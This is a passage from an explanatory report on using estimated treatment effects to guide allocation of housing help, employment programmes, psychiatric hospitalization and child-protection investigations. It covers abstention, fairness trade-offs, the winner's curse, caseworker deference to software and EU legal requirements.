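6. A second agent, which had no part in drafting the advice, checks the report for claims that the design cannot support. Anyone who changes the design after seeing the estimate records what they changed and why.

At the housing service, family support would come up in the second step, when the caseworker mentions that relatives often drive clients to their interviews. The service could then stop the analysis and start recording family support, instead of telling clients about a 10-point gain that might not exist.

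The caseworker may not see why arrears at six months should come off the list, and a statistician would not know about the relatives, so both need to work on the page. Reviewing one page takes a statistician far less time than doing the whole analysis, and several small agencies could share a statistician. *CausalVerify* gives this arrangement some indirect support, since models did much better when given a correct design, but its reference designs came from researchers and AI agents. It did not test whether caseworkers can supply the missing facts, or whether managers would accept being told that their records are not enough to answer the question.

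## Turning estimates into recommendations, and knowing when to withhold them

Once the housing service has an estimate it trusts, it still has to turn that estimate into advice. The simplest *treatment rule* recommends help when the average gain among people like this client is larger than the cost, c:

Recommend if CATE(x) > c

Dawid and Senn defend the same rule with zero in place of the cost c. Suppose a place with a case manager costs $4,000, and the city will pay up to $80,000 for each extra person in stable housing. Then c is 4,000/80,000, or 5 percentage points. Severe clients gain 10 points and mild clients gain nothing, so the service recommends case management only to severe clients.

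The city pays the $4,000, while the client gives up time, privacy and perhaps some independence. If the service turns her down because of the budget, the adviser should tell her so, because "the city won't pay for this" and "this wouldn't help you" mean different things to someone deciding whether to look for help elsewhere.

### Acting on an uncertain estimate

The estimated gain of 10 points for severe clients has a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 21. A service that acts on the point estimate would recommend case management because 10 is more than 5, but a cautious service that waits until the lower end of the interval is above 5 would not. The table shows how often each service would recommend case management if it repeated the study many times.

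| True gain | Worth the cost? | Acts on the point estimate | Acts only if the lower bound is above 5 points |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| 10 points | Yes | 82% | 15% |
| 5 points | Break-even | 50% | 2.5% |
| 0 points | No | 18% | 0.2% |

The cautious service almost never wastes a place, but it fails to recommend worthwhile help 85% of the time. If true gains of 10 and 0 were equally likely, caution would be the better policy only if wasting a place were nearly four times as bad as failing to recommend worthwhile help. That weighting may be reasonable for a treatment that confines people or could kill them, but it is harder to defend for visits from a caseworker.

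Both services have to answer yes or no. *Abstention* adds a third option: the software makes no recommendation and leaves the choice to a person or a safe default. One version recommends help if the whole interval is above c, recommends against it if the whole interval is below c, and otherwise abstains. It would abstain for severe clients. A client could still get help without a recommendation if she wanted a place and the service had one free.

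In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) build abstention into the search for a rule. Their method uses half of the records to find the rule with the best estimated results and every rule that does nearly as well. It changes each near-best rule to abstain wherever that rule disagrees with the best one, then uses the other half to choose among the modified rules.

An abstention receives the expected score of a coin toss between the two answers, plus a small bonus p. Abstaining is therefore better than either answer when the true effect is between −2p and 2p. The bonus also makes the method's guarantee improve faster with more data. Quadrupling the number of records cuts the upper bound on how far the method can fall short of the best rule to roughly a quarter, compared with about half without the bonus.

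The guarantee requires unconfoundedness and overlap, and it is useful only if the bonus for abstaining is real, meaning that the person who decides instead does better than a coin toss. Suppose the right choice leaves a client 10 points better off than the wrong one. A caseworker who chooses correctly 80% of the time then does (0.8 − 0.5) × 10 = 3 points better on average than a coin toss. If she is right only half the time, the bonus is zero, and abstaining only replaces the software's guess with hers.

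An agency should be especially cautious about refusing someone help on the basis of a small predicted benefit. *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* tested a model on data from 1,589 participants in five randomized trials of online therapy. The model consistently ranked new patients by how much they would benefit, yet withholding therapy from those with low predicted benefit led to worse outcomes overall. Many patients near the bottom of the ranking probably still benefited from therapy.

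### Side effects

Case management may also do harm that the housing outcome doesn't measure. Suppose a fifth of severe clients have jobs, and weekday appointments cause a fifth of those with jobs to lose them, which is 4% of all severe clients. If losing a job counts half as much as losing a home, the average net gain is 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 8 points, still above the cut-off of 5.

But that average combines two different groups. Clients without a job gain the full 10 points. For clients with one, the 20-point risk of losing it, weighted at one half, cancels the gain, so the rule should recommend case management only to clients without jobs, or the service should offer evening appointments. The weight is also a value judgment, and the adviser can ask the client about it, since someone who has just found work after years without it may value a job as much as a home.

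### Too few places

When places are scarce, the cost of giving one to a client includes what it would have done for somebody else. Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, turn this into a price for each kind of help. Their rule puts each person on the waiting list for the option k with the highest value of

Pr(Y(k) = 1 | X = x) − price(k)

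and hands out places in order of arrival. Suppose the housing service has 200 clients in each of three groups, 200 case-management places and 200 flats with on-site support. Prices of 5 points for case management and 45 for a flat fill every place exactly:

| Difficulty | No help | Case management | Flat with support | Waiting list |
| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: | :--- |
| Extreme | 20 | 22 − 5 = 17 | 80 − 45 = 35 | Flat |
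| Severe | 40 | 50 − 5 = 45 | 75 − 45 = 30 | Case management |
| Mild | 80 | 80 − 5 = 75 | 85 − 45 = 40 | None |

This allocation houses 120 extra people through the flats and 20 through case management. A flat would raise a severe client's chances of being housed by 35 percentage points and a case manager by only 10, but she gets the case manager because someone in extreme difficulty would gain even more from the flat. This is awkward for the adviser, who can honestly tell her that case management is the best help the service can offer her, but has to admit that a flat would help her more.

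### Fairness constraints

Suppose the city council requires the extreme and severe groups to receive equal numbers of flats. Each group gets 100, and the 200 case-management places go to everyone else in those groups. The number of extra people housed falls from 140 to 107 (60 + 35 from the flats and 2 + 10 from case management). Tang and colleagues' method can enforce this requirement by adjusting the prices separately for each group. The loss is large because the groups differ so much in what they gain from a flat, and it would be close to zero if they gained about the same.

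Equal shares are only one idea of fairness. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux et al., 2022) compares two others. *Improvement* is how much better off a group is, on average, than if its members had all received the least useful option. *Regret* is how much worse off it is, on average, than if they had all received the most useful one.

Suppose the service holds a lottery that gives a flat to half of each group and nothing to the rest. The extreme group improves by 30 points on average and the severe group by 17.5, so the lottery appears to favour the extreme group. But the extreme group also falls 30 points short of what flats for everyone would have achieved, while the severe group falls 17.5 short. By regret, which measures this shortfall, the lottery favours the severe group. Mashiat and colleagues prove that no allocation can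 equalize both measures unless the groups have the same average difference between their best and worst options. Here those differences are 60 and 35 points. A council that asks only for a "fair" allocation therefore leaves the choice between improvement and regret to whoever writes the software.

### The best-looking option is usually overrated

The housing client might also ask which of several services to choose. Suppose five local charities each truly raise her chances by 5 points, and each charity's estimated effect has a standard error of 5 points. Some estimates will be too high by chance, and an adviser who picks the highest will usually pick one of those. The largest of five independent normal errors averages about 1.16 standard errors, so the winner appears on average to add

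5 + 1.16 × 5 ≈ 10.8 points

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Choosing the winner doesn't harm the client here, since the charities are equally good, but promising her 10.8 points or asking her to move across town for them does.

A confidence interval does not protect against this unless the analyst allows for the selection. If none of the five charities had any effect, there would still be a 12% chance that at least one had a 95% interval entirely above zero. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives a correction to the interval that adapts to how strong the selection is. The correction also works when the "winner" is the group of people who seem to benefit most from a treatment, so an analyst can use it when choosing which clients to prioritize.

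A simpler precaution is to pull the estimates towards their average. Suppose the five estimates are 12, 8, 5, 2 and −2 points. Their variance is 29, and a standard error of 5 would produce a variance of 25 even if the charities were identical. Only about 4/29, or 14%, of the variance seems to reflect real differences between the charities. A better estimate for the top charity is therefore 5 + 0.14 × 7 ≈ 6 points.

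Treatment rules have the same problem on a larger scale, because they choose the treatment that looks best for each client. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported gains from such rules. All but two used a model's predictions to fill in unobserved outcomes. They then simulated the placement of refugees in cities, in a world where no rule could raise employment above what random placement achieved. The usual method still produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the range of 22–75% reported in published studies of refugee placement.

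The problem remained even when the data were split so that one model chose the rule and another evaluated it. Both models can make the same mistakes, for instance by pulling their estimates towards zero where data are thin, and the rule then favours options that both overrate. The problem also remained with an accurate, well-calibrated model and random assignment in the original data. A safer check is to use the weighting method for off-policy evaluation on people whose data played no part in choosing the rule. With dozens of cities, few people will have gone where the rule would send them, so the result can be very imprecise.

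False gains in a simulation do not prove that the published gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the refugee teams produced new estimates in 2026 that did not depend on predicted outcomes, and these supported a gain. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani (2025) suggests choosing a rule partly for its chance of showing a statistically significant improvement in new data. That may mean choosing a rule with a smaller predicted benefit because the benefit is easier to verify.

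### How many clients might the help harm?

Even a perfectly estimated CATE leaves open how many people the treatment harms. In the severe group, 50% of clients are in stable housing with a case manager and 40% without one. These two percentages are compatible with very different populations:

| | Case management harms nobody | Case management harms as many as possible |
| :--- | :---: | :---: |
| Housed only with a case manager (helped) | 10% | 50% |
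| Housed only without one (harmed) | 0% | 40% |
| Housed either way | 40% | 0% |
| Not housed either way | 50% | 10% |

Case management can harm at most 40% of clients, because only 40% keep their homes without help. In general, with p₁ and p₀ for the success rates with and without treatment,

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

The share of clients helped always equals the share harmed plus the average effect. Mueller and Pearl use this to criticize the *number needed to treat*, a common medical summary equal to one divided by the average effect. Here that number is ten, which doctors would usually read as ten clients treated for each one helped. But if case management harms 40% of clients, it helps one in two.

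A larger randomized trial would not narrow the range, because it would only measure the same two percentages more precisely. Data on what happens when people choose for themselves can sometimes narrow it. Suppose 60% of severe clients stay housed when they decide freely whether to have a case manager, but only 50% would if everyone had one. Then at least 10% must have kept their homes by declining, and case management would have harmed them. Mueller and Pearl's method therefore depends on the confounding that analysts usually try to remove. Choices provide information about hidden effects only when people or their caseworkers know something that isn't in the records.

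The housing service's own records do not narrow the range of possible harm. When caseworkers chose who got case management, 48% of severe clients were housed. That is between the 40% expected without case management and the 50% expected with it, and Mueller and Pearl's formulas still allow anything from 0% to 40% harmed. Recording a trait that strongly predicts housing would narrow the range more. Suppose half of the severe clients have a secure tenancy, and case management raises their success rate from 80% to 90% and the other half's from 0% to 10%. The average gain is still 10 points, but case management can harm at most 10% of the first half and nobody in the other, or 5% overall.

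### Should that kind of harm change the decision?

Suppose the service decides that causing one client to lose a home is twice as bad as failing to prevent a loss. If case management helps 10% of clients and harms nobody, its value is 10 − 2 × 0 = 10, and the service should offer it. If it helps 50% and harms 40%, its value is 50 − 2 × 40 = −30, and the service should refuse. In both cases, offering it to everyone in the group leaves ten more people in every hundred with a home. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) therefore raises the same objection as Dawid and Senn, that such weighting leads to more deaths, and also disputes the claim that medical ethics and the law naturally support it.

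Mueller and Pearl reply, in effect, that people are entitled to care about more than the total. They imagine that the drug, which might save a tenth of patients and kill another tenth, also relieves pain. Someone in mild pain may sensibly refuse it, while someone in agony may accept the risk. The debate has continued, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) addresses the theory of decisions that take into account the outcomes people would have had under the other choice.

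For a public service deciding what to offer, the critics have the better case. If harm counts double, the decision changes once the share harmed passes 10%, and the service cannot tell from the severe group's data whether more than 10% of that group would be harmed. It would be denying people homes because of a number it cannot estimate. The client herself may still reasonably want to avoid the risk.

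Mueller and Pearl's most useful point is that if the data show a treatment must be harming a sizable share of people, it is worth finding out who they are. In their invented example, identifying the men the drug would kill and withholding it from them raises male survival from 49% to 70%. The housing service could ask former clients whether case management ever caused them to lose a home. If missed appointments led to evictions, the service could drop the attendance requirement, which would help more than telling every new client that the risk is "somewhere between 0% and 40%".

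### Hospitalizing suicidal veterans

*Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (Ross, Bossarte and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to build such a rule for people in a mental health crisis. It covers 196,610 visits by American veterans to emergency departments and urgent care clinics between 2010 and 2015, all for suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. The patients were mostly men, with a median age of 53, and 71.5% of the visits led to hospitalization. Within a year, 11.9% attempted suicide with hospitalization and 12.0% without it, so the average effect was close to zero.

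The effect differed for particular groups. Among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, hospitalization lowered the risk of another attempt by 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points, depending on diagnosis. For patients who had only suicidal thoughts, or whose attempt was two to seven days earlier, hospitalization mostly had no average effect. Sahai-Siddiqui (2025) notes in *Does Psychiatric Hospitalization Prevent Suicide Attempts?* that depressed patients were an exception, as they also seemed to benefit if their attempt was two to seven days earlier.

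Across all patients, the models estimated that hospitalization reduced the risk of a suicide attempt for 28.1% and increased it for 24.0%. The 24.0% are patients with unfavourable CATEs, meaning that they belong to groups whose average risk was higher with hospitalization. Most of them would probably have made no attempt either way. Hospitalization could not have caused 24% of patients to attempt suicide, because only about 12% of hospitalized patients made an attempt.

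Ross and colleagues trained their models on 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. They estimate that a rule based on the models' predicted effects would cut suicide attempts by 16% and hospitalizations by 13%. That is roughly two fewer attempts per 100 visits, and about 62% of visits would still lead to hospitalization. Mendoza's *Hospitalization Following Suicide Attempt May Benefit Some, but Individualized Approach Needed* quotes their conclusion that hospitalization is a reasonable default straight after an attempt but "not a justifiable default approach" for other suicidal patients.

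These estimates depend on unconfoundedness. If clinicians hospitalize people for signs of danger that the records miss, such as agitation or a definite plan, the 24.0% may include patients whom hospitalization helped. Ross and colleagues list confounding among seven limitations, along with errors in the records and the lack of data on alternatives to hospitalization.

No published trial appears to have tested the rule prospectively. *Precision Medicine for Suicide Prevention* (Interian, Kimbrel and colleagues, 2025) cites the estimated 16% reduction and calls for networks of trials that could test such treatment-matching rules. The nearest study tests a tool that shows clinicians a patient's probability of attempting suicide in the next month. Clinical Trials Finder lists the study as recruiting at Massachusetts General Hospital. It will randomly assign 4,000 patients to a clinician with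 or without the tool, according to Veeva's *Effectiveness and Implementation of a Clinician Decision Support System*.

The same design could test Ross and colleagues' rule, but this trial tests a risk score, not an estimated effect. Risk scores for suicide also have a poor record. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2011 analysis in which 97% of patients classed as high-risk did not die by suicide, and 60% of the patients who died by suicide had been classed as low-risk.

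### Does Allegheny County contradict this?

In Allegheny County, Emanuel and colleagues found that involuntary hospitalization nearly doubled deaths by suicide or overdose among patients on whom physicians would disagree. This can be consistent with an average effect of about zero among veterans. Suppose hospitalization lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 2 percentage points for the 50% of patients whom every physician would hospitalize, raises it by 2.5 points for the 40% on whom physicians would disagree, and makes no difference to the rest. The average effect is then 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 2.5 = 0, so a study of all patients would find no effect even though a study of only the disputed cases would find harm.

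The studies also measured different outcomes in different groups of patients. Ross and colleagues counted fatal and nonfatal attempts over a year among veterans, and included both voluntary and involuntary hospital stays. The Allegheny study counted deaths over three months among people brought in as possibly dangerous, and all the hospital stays were involuntary. Coercion, a lost job or a lower tolerance for opioids after a hospital stay might raise deaths without raising attempts by much.

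Both results are reasons not to make hospitalization automatic when the case for it is doubtful, but neither validates the other's details. The Allegheny study was too small to show which patients were harmed, so it cannot confirm that Ross and colleagues' rule would pick the right ones. A Pittsburgh hospital would need to test the veterans' rule before adopting it, because its patients would be younger, more of them would be women, and they would be treated in a different health system.

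### Homeless services in Los Angeles and St. Louis

Most prediction tools for homelessness do not estimate treatment effects. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) classed only about a quarter of the algorithms it reviewed as tools for allocating resources, and found that designers of tools for predicting harm often treated high risk as a reason to prioritize someone. Caseworkers in Los Angeles similarly used the VI-SPDAT questionnaire, with scores of 8 or more pointing to permanent supportive housing, 4 to 7 to a short-term rent subsidy, and lower scores to basic services only. These cut-offs were not based on evidence about what each kind of help achieved, or on how many units were available.

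Tang and colleagues applied their pricing rule to the county's records and estimate that it would raise the rate of exit from homelessness by 5.16%, so that about 500 more people would leave homelessness each year. The number of housing units is fixed, so the gain comes from giving some of them to different people. Someone with a high score who now has priority for permanent housing could get a rent subsidy instead, because the model predicts that another person would gain more from the unit. If the prediction is wrong about her, she may become homeless again.

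Race was a particular concern. Black people made up 9% of the county's population but 40% of its homeless population, according to a 2018 report by the local homelessness authority. Racial groups received housing at equal rates, but Black residents of permanent supportive housing returned to homelessness more often. Because equal access had not produced equal results, the authority would have to choose between them. Tang and colleagues found that requiring either one would reduce the overall gain very little.

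*Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2022) presents a rule that is easier to explain, for allocating housing to homeless young people in the United States. The rule sorts them into a few queues according to how much each kind of housing seems to help them, and fixes in advance which housing each queue can receive, so a young person can learn on arrival what she is eligible for. The researchers estimate that exits from homelessness would be 7% higher for Black clients and 15% higher for clients under 17, with waits as short as with a single queue for everyone.

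Mashiat and colleagues used earlier predictions of how likely each household in the St. Louis region was to return to homelessness after emergency shelter, transitional housing or rapid rehousing, which helps people move quickly into rented homes. Groups of households differed in how much they stood to gain from the better options. Measuring improvement and measuring regret led to opposite conclusions about whether caseworkers' actual allocation favoured households with children or those without. An agency that wants to know who lost out therefore needs to choose a measure before it looks at the results. Otherwise, it can pick whichever one makes its decisions look fair.

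All of these estimates come from past records rather than from trying a new rule on real clients. Where a study judges its rule by predicted outcomes, the apparent gain may be partly or wholly due to the winner's curse. The recorded outcome is also narrow, because agencies usually learn that someone is homeless again when she returns to a shelter or meets an outreach worker. A person who leaves the county, dies or gives up on the system can therefore look like a success. A rule that maximizes recorded exits could then favour people who are likely to disappear from the records, and the people it passes over would have no way to find out why.

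## Giving the recommendation to a caseworker or clinician

Many agencies give the recommendation to a caseworker or clinician first, so that she can add information missing from the file, explain the estimate to the client and reject recommendations that look wrong. Whether clients benefit depends on how she responds to the software. If there are two options and she rejects 20 of every 100 recommendations, her rejections help overall only if more than 10 of those 20 recommendations were wrong, counting every mistake equally. She may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and experiments have found both errors.

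### Swiss caseworkers who ignored the predictions

Caseworkers in Swiss employment offices decide which programme, if any, an unemployed person should attend. Lechner and Smith's *What is the value added by caseworkers?* (2005) found that the caseworkers' choices in 1998 led to about as much employment as random assignment would have. Statistical rules would have led to substantially more, even with limited programme places. These comparisons use administrative records and so depend on unconfoundedness, but the Swiss government found them convincing enough to pay for an experiment.

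Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009), in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, describe the result. Their system learned from the records of 460,442 people who had registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003. For each current jobseeker aged 25 to 55, it predicted the number of months of stable employment over the next year under each option, counting only jobs that lasted at least three months. It updated the predictions every two weeks. One jobseeker's looked like this:

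| If the jobseeker starts now | Predicted months in stable employment |
| :--- | :---: |
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer skills training | 6.1 |
| Further training in own occupation | 5.7 |
| Language training | 4.1 |
| Temporary subsidized work | 3.0 |
| Job-search and personality courses | 2.7 |

The screen used green for every option that might be the best, given statistical error, and red for the worst. In this case, the top two options were green.

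The researchers randomized caseworkers, because a caseworker who saw predictions for only some of her clients might have applied what she learned to the others. In 21 offices across five regions, 146 caseworkers got access to the predictions and 137 did not. Those with access had a one-hour introduction and could look up any of their clients on a website. They could still choose any programme or none, but jobseekers who refused an assigned programme lost benefits.

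The experiment ran from early summer to December 2005. It covered 18,713 jobseekers whose caseworkers had access and 16,677 whose caseworkers did not. (J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland* mistakes these for numbers of caseworkers.)

Access to the predictions made no difference to the choice of programme. In both the group with access and the group without, 12% of jobseekers got the option with the highest prediction within 90 days, and 29% got one of the options marked as best. Caseworkers looked at the predictions for only 37% of the jobseekers they could have checked, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any. Hardly any caseworkers in Geneva looked at them, so the researchers left Geneva out of most of the analysis.

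Looking at the predictions did not seem to change much either. The researchers used randomly assigned access to the predictions as an instrumental variable for looking at them, and nearly all the estimated effects on the choice of programme were small and statistically insignificant. They found no clear effect on employment. The employment result cannot show whether the predictions were any good, since hardly anyone acted on them.

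Behncke and colleagues rule out the possibility that caseworkers were already choosing what the system would have recommended, because the recommendations differed clearly from the choices of caseworkers without access to the system. The researchers think caseworkers either trusted their own judgment more or saw the system as a threat to their independence. Canada had abandoned a similar tool before trying it in the field, partly because staff feared for their jobs. The Swiss result is more striking because the researchers had excluded caseworkers who said beforehand that they were unwilling to take part.

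Some caseworkers may also have had different aims. In a survey, about 25% of Swiss caseworkers named a rapid return to work as their main goal for low-skilled clients, while 40% named improving the client's personal situation. A caseworker who wants to help someone recover from the shock of losing a job has a reason to disregard a prediction about months of employment. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that front-line staff who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it.

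Caseworkers who are free to ignore a system may do so, but taking away that freedom damages their motivation and loses what only they know about the client. After the experiment, the 2007 version of *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* concluded that an agency must either restrict caseworkers' discretion or reward them for complying. The 2009 version suggests bonuses during a pilot, so that researchers can at least find out whether the predictions work. That seems reasonable for a pilot, but in an ordinary service a bonus would pay caseworkers not to refuse recommendations, and their power to refuse is one of the main reasons for involving them.

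### Professionals who follow too readily

By contrast, officials at another Swiss agency fifteen years later followed nearly all the recommendations they received. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the migration authority, which assigns refugees to cantons, the country's 26 regions. For a random half of cases, software recommended cantons to maximize predicted employment within fixed quotas. For the other half, it picked a canton at random under the same quotas. Placement officers could override any recommendation and did not know which kind they had. They followed 96.5% of the optimized recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones.

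Over three years, the optimized recommendations raised the share of months refugees spent in work by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), from 22.3%. The officers' judgment is unlikely to explain this gain, since they were just as willing to accept a randomly chosen canton. The officers may have had little to add, because they work from files and never meet the refugees.

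The officers' approval did not protect refugees when the software's predictions stopped working. The software was trained on pre-pandemic data, and it had no detectable benefit for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021. Placements still followed its rankings, and the officers could hardly have noticed the problem because the outcome takes three years to observe.

Several differences between the two Swiss agencies might explain the contrast. The employment caseworkers met their clients about once a month and had to open a separate website to see the predictions. The placement officers saw a recommendation for every case as part of their job, and these recommendations replaced a procedure in which employment prospects had played no role.

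Following the software helped less in medical experiments that included wrong advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. An AI model estimated the chance of each of three possible causes. Where the model was mostly wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without its predictions and 50% of the time with them.

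The researchers also tried hiding the wrong predictions and telling clinicians that the model "defers to you". This restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left conditions untreated more often than they had without AI. Software may therefore change what people do even when it abstains from giving advice. The experiment also tested abstention under favorable circumstances, because the researchers already knew which predictions were wrong.

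Other recent experiments point the same way:

- In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI support. They switched to the AI's side of a clinical cut-off 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38.
- NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial took place in Pakistan in 2025.

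Experience offers some protection against wrong recommendations. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers reason to trust the rest. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

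All of these experiments used test cases, and in many of them the advice was wrong far more often than a decent product's would be. Doctors may be more careful with real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's report were indistinguishable from the notes of doctors without one. The doctors therefore do not appear to have copied the report, but the comparison cannot show whether they would have caught a serious error.

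A caseworker who receives an estimated treatment effect is in a harder position than any of these doctors. A radiologist can look at the mammogram again, but a caseworker can never see what would have happened to the client under the other option. People defer more to software when its advice is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

### Overrides that seem to have helped

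The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They can investigate only about 30%. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly gave the teams a risk score for some families and not others, in a trial with 4,681 children. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted whether the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. Teams could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where they had it.

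Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, though this was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). A broader index of harm, built from six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Teams with the score investigated different families from teams without it, but no more families overall and no more of those with high scores. The children they did not investigate came to less harm than the children that teams without the score did not investigate.

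The teams' decisions not to follow a high score look sensible in hindsight. Among children with the top score whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the tool, but only 0.1 above when they had it. Grimon and Mills also simulated a rule that automatically investigated the highest-scoring 30%. Even on assumptions that favoured the rule, it did no better than teams with the score. However, nobody tried the rule on real families, and the difference between its results and the teams' was not statistically significant.

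The score measured risk, and the workers may have judged for themselves whether an investigation would help. Many high-scoring families had been investigated recently, so another visit might have achieved little. The workers also knew that the score summarized the family's history but did not account for the new allegation, which they had just heard read aloud. Their notes suggest that the score led them to focus on what it left out, because they wrote more about who had custody and what had changed since earlier reports.

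This addresses the Swiss dilemma better than a bonus for compliance does. The teams had to reach a unanimous decision, someone usually looked up the score during the discussion, and nobody had to follow it. Grimon and Mills did not vary these features, so they cannot say which ones mattered.

### What the caseworker should see

At the housing service, a useful screen for a client in severe difficulty could be quite short:

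| What to show | What the caseworker reads |
| :--- | :--- |
| The comparison | A case manager within two weeks, compared with the usual waiting list |
| Both outcomes | Of 100 clients like this, about 50 are in stable housing after a year with a case manager and 40 without |
| The range | The true difference could be anything from 1 fewer to 21 more |
| People in the data | 400 earlier clients with a case manager, 100 without |
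| Not recorded | Help from relatives; whether appointments would clash with a job |

An estimate is easy to misread if the comparison is unclear. In the Swiss system, "no programme" meant no programme for now, and perhaps one later. This option had the most favourable number on the screen, and a caseworker who took it to mean no programme at all would have misunderstood that number.

The range and the two counts show how far a caseworker or clinician can rely on the estimate, which a green label or a reassuring total of 500 clients would hide. The range covers only chance error, so if a modest unmeasured factor could reverse the advice, the screen should include a sentence saying so.

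The last row shows the caseworker where her own knowledge might matter, but she needs some guidance on how to use it. If she learns that a client has helpful relatives, she knows that the client's chances are better, but not whether a case manager would help the client more or less. By contrast, a clash between case management and the client's working hours changes the effect that case management would have.

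Designers often add an explanation of why the model produced its estimate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that such explanations do not consistently reduce undue deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. A list of the traits that raised the estimate also cannot reveal confounding. The Colorado workers used individual scores well without receiving an explanation of them.

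The service should ask caseworkers for a short written reason both when they accept the recommendation and when they refuse it. If only refusals need paperwork, a busy caseworker has an incentive to accept.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those public authorities use to allocate benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. The design must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires an agency using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

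An agency cannot avoid these duties just by calling the software advisory. Article 6 exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, but never those that profile people. Predicting someone's prospects from their personal records would normally count as profiling.

The agency must also tell people that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. If such a decision seriously affects someone, Article 86 entitles them to a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not expressly entitle them to the range around an estimate or the number of people it is based on.

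The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, including public benefits, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

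Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that a caseworker signs might still count as an automated decision if staff approve nearly every one. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough.

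A legal power to refuse a recommendation is of little use to a caseworker who cannot tell when to use it, and the trial in Pakistan suggests that training alone may not teach her this. An agency can test its staff with practice cases that include some plainly wrong recommendations, such as appointments during a client's working hours, and count how many of these they catch.

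## Giving advice directly to people who cannot check it

A person who asks a chatbot for advice has to spot for herself the problems that a caseworker might have caught, such as a recommendation that clashes with her job.

Suppose a tenant who is two months behind on her rent asks a chatbot whether to move out before her landlord goes to court. The chatbot advises her to leave, because that will keep an eviction off her record. The answer contains no statistics, but it makes a causal claim, which is that she will fare better if she leaves than if she does something else. Nobody has estimated that effect for people in her position. The chatbot learned from general text such as legal guides and forum posts, whose authors were writing for tenants in general or for one particular tenant who wasn't her. When it does draw on research, the finding is usually an average over a different group of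 people. (An AI agent that analysed client records itself could also be badly wrong. When Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, had ChatGPT Codex 5.2 write programs to estimate treatment effects, two of the 17 that ran had errors in the billions.)

### How a reasonable answer does harm

Suppose 30% of tenants like her are in stable housing a year after moving out, compared with 20% of those who wait for the landlord to evict them. The chatbot is right that moving out is better than waiting for eviction, by 10 percentage points, but it left out a local fund that pays off rent arrears. Of the tenants the fund helps, 50% are in stable housing after a year. If she qualifies, moving out instead of using the fund lowers her chance of stable housing by 20 points.

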